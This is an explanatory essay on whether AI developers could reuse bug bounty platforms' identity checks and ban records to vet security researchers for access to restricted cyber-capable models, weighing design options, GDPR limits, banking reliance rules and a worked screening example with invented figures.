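| Whether the account is individual or business | A whole team can work through one business account |

The table leaves out the tax form, because US law restricts what a payer may do with details it collected for backup withholding.

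The statement also needs a code that identifies Ana to OpenAI. HackerOne should use the same code each time she links an OpenAI account, so that OpenAI can tell when two accounts were linked by the same person. Otherwise, Ana could vouch for a dozen accounts and sell 11 of them. HackerOne should use a different code for Anthropic, to keep the two developers from combining their records about her. The statement should also name OpenAI as its recipient, so that nobody could copy it and present it elsewhere.

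HackerOne's confirmation to OpenAI wouldn't have to include Ana's name. HackerOne could keep the name and agree to release it only in specified cases, such as after a court order. OpenAI would probably object, with some reason, because without her name it couldn't search sanctions lists itself and would depend on HackerOne's records and cooperation to find her after an attack. Withholding her name might also weaken the deterrent.

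HackerOne's ID check lasts 12 months, but the attestation should expire much sooner. If it lasted 30 days and HackerOne renewed it automatically while Ana's account was in good standing, a ban would cause it to lapse within a month, without HackerOne reporting anything about her to OpenAI. OpenAI would know only that the attestation had lapsed, which could also happen if she forgot to renew her passport or gave up bug hunting. The sensible response would be to suspend her access and offer her Persona's check. OpenAI already allows for something similar, since a user can remain identity-verified while their access is suspended over account security.

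### Telling a developer about a ban

HackerOne could instead notify OpenAI as soon as it banned somebody. This would be faster, but OpenAI would need to know the reason for the ban. Bugcrowd bans people for sending reports in bulk, which is a nuisance but hardly suggests that they would carry out a serious cyberattack. A ban for submitting an altered passport is much more relevant, because it undermines the evidence that OpenAI relied on. Extortion and testing without permission are more serious still. HackerOne would have to distinguish these cases, give the person a way to appeal, and tell OpenAI if it reversed the ban.

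AI developers already share another kind of warning through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. The forum's *Progress Update* describes rules for sharing information about threats to AI models, including potential threat actors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the forum to detect attempts to copy their models in breach of their terms of service.

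So competing AI developers can cooperate against people who break their rules. But they have less reason to warn each other about a bounty hunter who attacks a shop's website, because that doesn't harm them directly as model copying does. A bounty platform would also need its own agreement with the developers. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) still calls for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing information, so developers may be unsure how much they can safely disclose even to one another.

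### A profile link, an account login or a digital wallet

A login is only one way for Ana to bring HackerOne's evidence to a developer.

The simplest option is a link to her public profile, which Anthropic accepts as supporting evidence. Cyber Security News reports that HackerOne removes the green badge when a researcher's verification lapses, so a developer that returned to the page would notice the lapse. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at an independent source, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. HackerOne's page meets that standard for tidepool's record, but it doesn't let Anthropic confirm that tidepool is Ana.

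A login fills this gap, and smaller companies already use similar methods. Karam's *How does identity verification work?* describes a service that lets freelancers prove they own profiles on sites such as Upwork and Fiverr. A browser extension confirms that the freelancer is logged in to the profile, and Karam considers this the strongest of the service's three methods. Anthropic also links accounts for people who use Claude through another company's product. That company provides an enrollment link, which Anthropic says expires quickly, and the user signs in to connect the two accounts. The user then applies to Anthropic for approval in the usual way. An attestation would need much the same connection, plus a signed statement from the platform.

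The third possibility is a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official credentials. EU law requires every member country to offer its citizens and residents at least one by the end of 2026. Ana could use a Portuguese wallet to send OpenAI government-backed identity details, which would be much better evidence of her name than a photograph of her passport. She wouldn't need HackerOne for this, but OpenAI would learn nothing about tidepool from it.

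HackerOne could also issue its attestation as a credential for Ana to keep in the wallet and present when she chose. The EU rules let her disclose only what a particular company needs, such as that she is over 18, without giving her date of birth. They also stop issuers from tracking where she uses a credential unless she allows it, so HackerOne wouldn't learn which AI companies she deals with. If HackerOne banned her, it wouldn't know which companies to warn, so it would have to mark the credential as revoked and leave developers to check.

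| Method | Does it tie Ana to tidepool? | Does the developer get her name? | How would the developer learn of a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile link | No | Only if it is on the page | By revisiting the page |
| HackerOne login | Yes | Only if HackerOne includes it | From HackerOne, or when the attestation lapses |
| HackerOne credential in a wallet | Yes, if HackerOne issues it after a login | Only if Ana discloses it | By looking up the credential's status |
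| Government identity in a wallet | No | Yes | It wouldn't |

The EU wallet is promising but won't help Ana with Anthropic yet, because Anthropic accepts only physical identity documents. Meera can't get the wallet because she lives in India. A login would work for both women if their platforms supported it, so it is the most practical way to start.

### What EU data protection law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to HackerOne's handling of Ana's data because HackerOne offers its services to people in the EU. As a Belgian company, Intigriti must follow the GDPR for all its researchers, including any in India.

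Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. HackerOne collected Ana's passport to pay her and control who submits reports. Helping OpenAI decide who may use an AI model is a new purpose. Without her consent, HackerOne would have to consider how closely the purposes are related, what she would reasonably expect, how sensitive the data is, how the new use might affect her, and what safeguards it could add. HackerOne could argue that both purposes concern trust in security researchers, but Ana could fairly reply that she showed her passport to get $2,000. HackerOne's argument would be weakest for her selfie, because the GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify someone.

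Asking Ana first avoids most of this difficulty. Her consent must be specific, informed and freely given, and she must be able to withdraw it. It would be hard to call her consent freely given if an attestation were the only way to get access, so OpenAI should keep Persona's check as an alternative. The GDPR also requires companies to use no more data than they need, which is a good reason for HackerOne to send the result of its check and not the passport image.

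Ana has a right to data portability, which sometimes lets her have one company send another the data she provided. She might get HackerOne to transfer her passport photograph, but OpenAI wants HackerOne's approval. The right probably doesn't cover that approval, because guidance from EU regulators excludes conclusions that a company has drawn itself.

Ban notices are harder to justify. They can't depend on consent, because the people HackerOne most wanted to report would withdraw it. HackerOne would have to show that preventing abuse was a legitimate interest that outweighed the person's interests. If HackerOne accused someone of extortion in the notice, it could also fall under the GDPR's stricter rule on data about criminal offenses, which private companies generally need specific legal authority to handle. Letting an attestation lapse without giving a reason would reveal much less, and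 would probably be safer in Europe.

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders, the EU's highest court held that producing a score automatically can itself count as an automated decision about a person if the lender relies heavily on it. If HackerOne generated its results automatically and OpenAI nearly always followed them, HackerOne might owe rejected researchers a human review, even though OpenAI made the final decision. The rule applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Whether losing access to an AI model is significant enough is unsettled, but a full-time bug bounty hunter would have a decent argument that it is.

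### What banks must do when they rely on another firm

Banks have long had rules for relying on another firm's identity check. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, which countries then write into law. Its Recommendation 17 lets countries allow a financial institution to rely on another firm's check under several conditions:

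- It must get the customer's identifying information immediately.
- It must make sure that it can get copies of the documents without delay if it asks.
- It must satisfy itself that the other firm is regulated and supervised for such checks, and consider the risks of the country where that firm is based.
- It remains ultimately responsible for the check.

The institution also has to keep monitoring the customer itself, because the recommendation covers only the initial checks.

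US rules for banks are similar but a little more lenient. The firm a bank relies on must be a federally regulated financial institution and certify every year that it is running its anti-money-laundering program. If the firm meets these conditions and the bank's reliance is reasonable, the bank isn't held responsible for the firm's mistakes.

These rules don't apply when OpenAI or Anthropic decides who may use a model for security work, but they show how unusual the proposed arrangement would be. A bank generally couldn't rely on HackerOne's check, because no financial regulator appears to supervise HackerOne for this purpose. An AI developer is free to accept the check, but without that supervision it would have to examine HackerOne's procedure itself.

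Developers should copy the rule on responsibility and remain responsible for the checks they rely on. HackerOne would lose relatively little if someone it had vouched for used an OpenAI model to attack a hospital, and it benefits when its hunters have better tools. If OpenAI could blame HackerOne for a bad attestation, neither company would have a strong reason to be careful. A developer that stays responsible has good reason to audit a sample of the platform's checks and stop accepting its attestations if too many are wrong. OpenAI already seems wary of relying on intermediaries. When it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier security model, Botcrawl reported that OpenAI might limit access through third-party platforms, where it could know less about the user and their purpose.

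Making copies of the documents available is more awkward. If HackerOne sent OpenAI a copy of every passport, the attestation wouldn't reduce the number of copies. OpenAI could instead agree to request a copy only when investigating serious misuse.

### An example with 10,000 applicants

The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has published how often dishonest applicants pass these checks. Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a model and 100 of them intend to misuse it. An ID check passes 95% of the 9,900 honest applicants and 60% of the 100 who intend misuse. The second rate is that high because many people who intend harm have genuine passports.

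| Screening | Honest applicants who pass | Intending misuse who pass | Share intending misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 100 | 1.00% |
| One ID check | 9,405 | 60 | 0.63% |
| A second, independent ID check | 8,935 | 36 | 0.40% |
| A second ID check that passes everyone who passed the first | 9,405 | 60 | 0.63% |
| One ID check, then a different signal | 7,524 | 6 | 0.08% |

The effect of each check depends on how much more often honest people pass it than people who intend misuse. Passing the ID check multiplies the odds that someone intends misuse by 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63. A second check with the same pass rates multiplies the odds by 0.63 again only if its errors are independent of the first check's.

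If the developer accepts HackerOne's result and skips its own ID check, the second row of the table shows the outcome. What the developer loses by skipping its check depends on how independent that check would have been. A completely independent check would have kept out another 24 people who intended misuse but also turned away 470 honest ones, while a check that repeated HackerOne's mistakes would have added nothing.

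The second case is probably closer to the truth. Someone who intends misuse but has a genuine passport and a matching face will pass any number of ID checks. Suppose 50 of the 60 who got through used their own passports and ten used false ones. If the second check caught five of those ten and passed every honest applicant, the share intending misuse would fall only from 0.63% to 0.58%. The second check could still be worthwhile, because people who go to the trouble of using a false passport may be more dangerous than average.

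The last row adds a signal that passes 80% of honest applicants and 10% of dishonest ones, which divides the odds that an applicant who passes is dishonest by eight. About five more independent ID checks would have the same effect but turn away slightly more honest people, and nobody is likely to find five whose errors are unrelated.

A long record of valid reports and good conduct might be a signal of this kind. Bugcrowd has introduced a profile badge for researchers with a consistent record of verified, professional submissions, but it created the badge to help its staff and customers prioritize reports, not to predict who would misuse an AI model. The true pass rate for people intending misuse could be well above 10%, because a skilled attacker can also write excellent bug reports.

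The better signal also has a drawback. Requiring it turns away 1,881 honest people who passed the ID check, or about 35 for each person it keeps out who intended misuse. If the signal depends on a track record, most of those honest people will be beginners. A developer might accept turning away that many for a model that can break into well-defended networks, but not for one that only reviews code.

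Six people who intend misuse still get through, and the example can't show how much harm they would do. If they are the six most capable of the original 100, the danger has fallen much less than the percentage suggests. The developer would still have to watch how approved people use the model.

### Fewer copies of the passport

The best argument for reuse is that an AI developer can't leak identity documents it never collected. Such leaks have happened at several companies. In June 2024, 404 Media reported that login details for AU10TIX, a verification vendor whose customers included Uber and TikTok, had been exposed online for more than a year. The logins gave access to a system with links to images of people's identity documents. In July 2025, a breach at Tea, a dating-safety app, exposed about 72,000 images, including about 13,000 selfies and photo IDs that women had submitted to verify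 their accounts. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside customer service company might have exposed ID photographs from about 70,000 users.

Many of the Discord users had sent their IDs to appeal a decision about their age. People who fail an automated check often send their documents to a support team, so a company can expose documents even if its verification vendor is secure. Reusing an earlier check would spare Ana from sending her documents to Persona, although Veriff and Jumio would still have what she had already given them.

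Reuse would also create a new record at HackerOne linking hackers' real names to the AI models they use. Criminals who stole it could use it to choose whom to target for unpublished exploits. HackerOne could reduce this risk by deleting each entry soon after the attestation expired, which would be another reason to keep attestations short-lived.

Repeating fewer checks would help people who pass most of them but not all. Even the best of the five products that Fatima and colleagues tested rejected about one in ten genuine users, so Ana risks being rejected each time another company asks for her passport.

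Carrying bans over between services would make it harder for a banned user to move to another one. Under the current promises, bans could carry over only from HackerOne to Anthropic. HackerOne could let an attestation lapse after a ban, but Anthropic would have to change its promise on sharing identity data before it could report Ana to HackerOne by name for misusing Claude.

### Shared errors, double exclusion and lost pseudonyms

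The companies' separate checks currently provide some protection. Somebody who fools Veriff with a forged passport still has to fool Persona before using a restricted model. If both AI developers accepted HackerOne's attestation instead, one mistake by Veriff would get that person past the identity checks for all three services. OpenAI and Anthropic already share this weakness, because both use Persona. A developer could limit the problem by accepting attestations only for its lowest level of access and running its own check before granting more.

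Reusing a platform's check can also repeat its mistaken refusals. A researcher whose national ID card isn't on Veriff's list can't submit to HackerOne's bounty programs. If OpenAI accepted only HackerOne's attestation, that researcher couldn't use the model either. Leaving Persona's check open to everyone fixes this if Persona recognizes the card. A mistaken ban could still take away someone's income and tools on the same day, so a developer should treat a platform's ban as grounds for a review and not end access automatically.

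An attestation could protect Ana's pseudonym better than Anthropic's current rules do. HackerOne could privately confirm to Anthropic that the name on her passport belongs to tidepool, so she wouldn't have to put that name on her public profile, where the shop could see it.

Meera would have to give up more. The project that paid monsoon never asked for her name, so neither it nor the bounty platform could confirm who she is. They could confirm only that whoever controls the monsoon account found and reported a serious flaw. If she then showed Persona her passport, the AI developer would be the first company to hold both her legal name and her record as monsoon. She would have to decide whether access to the model was worth linking the two, which she couldn't undo later.
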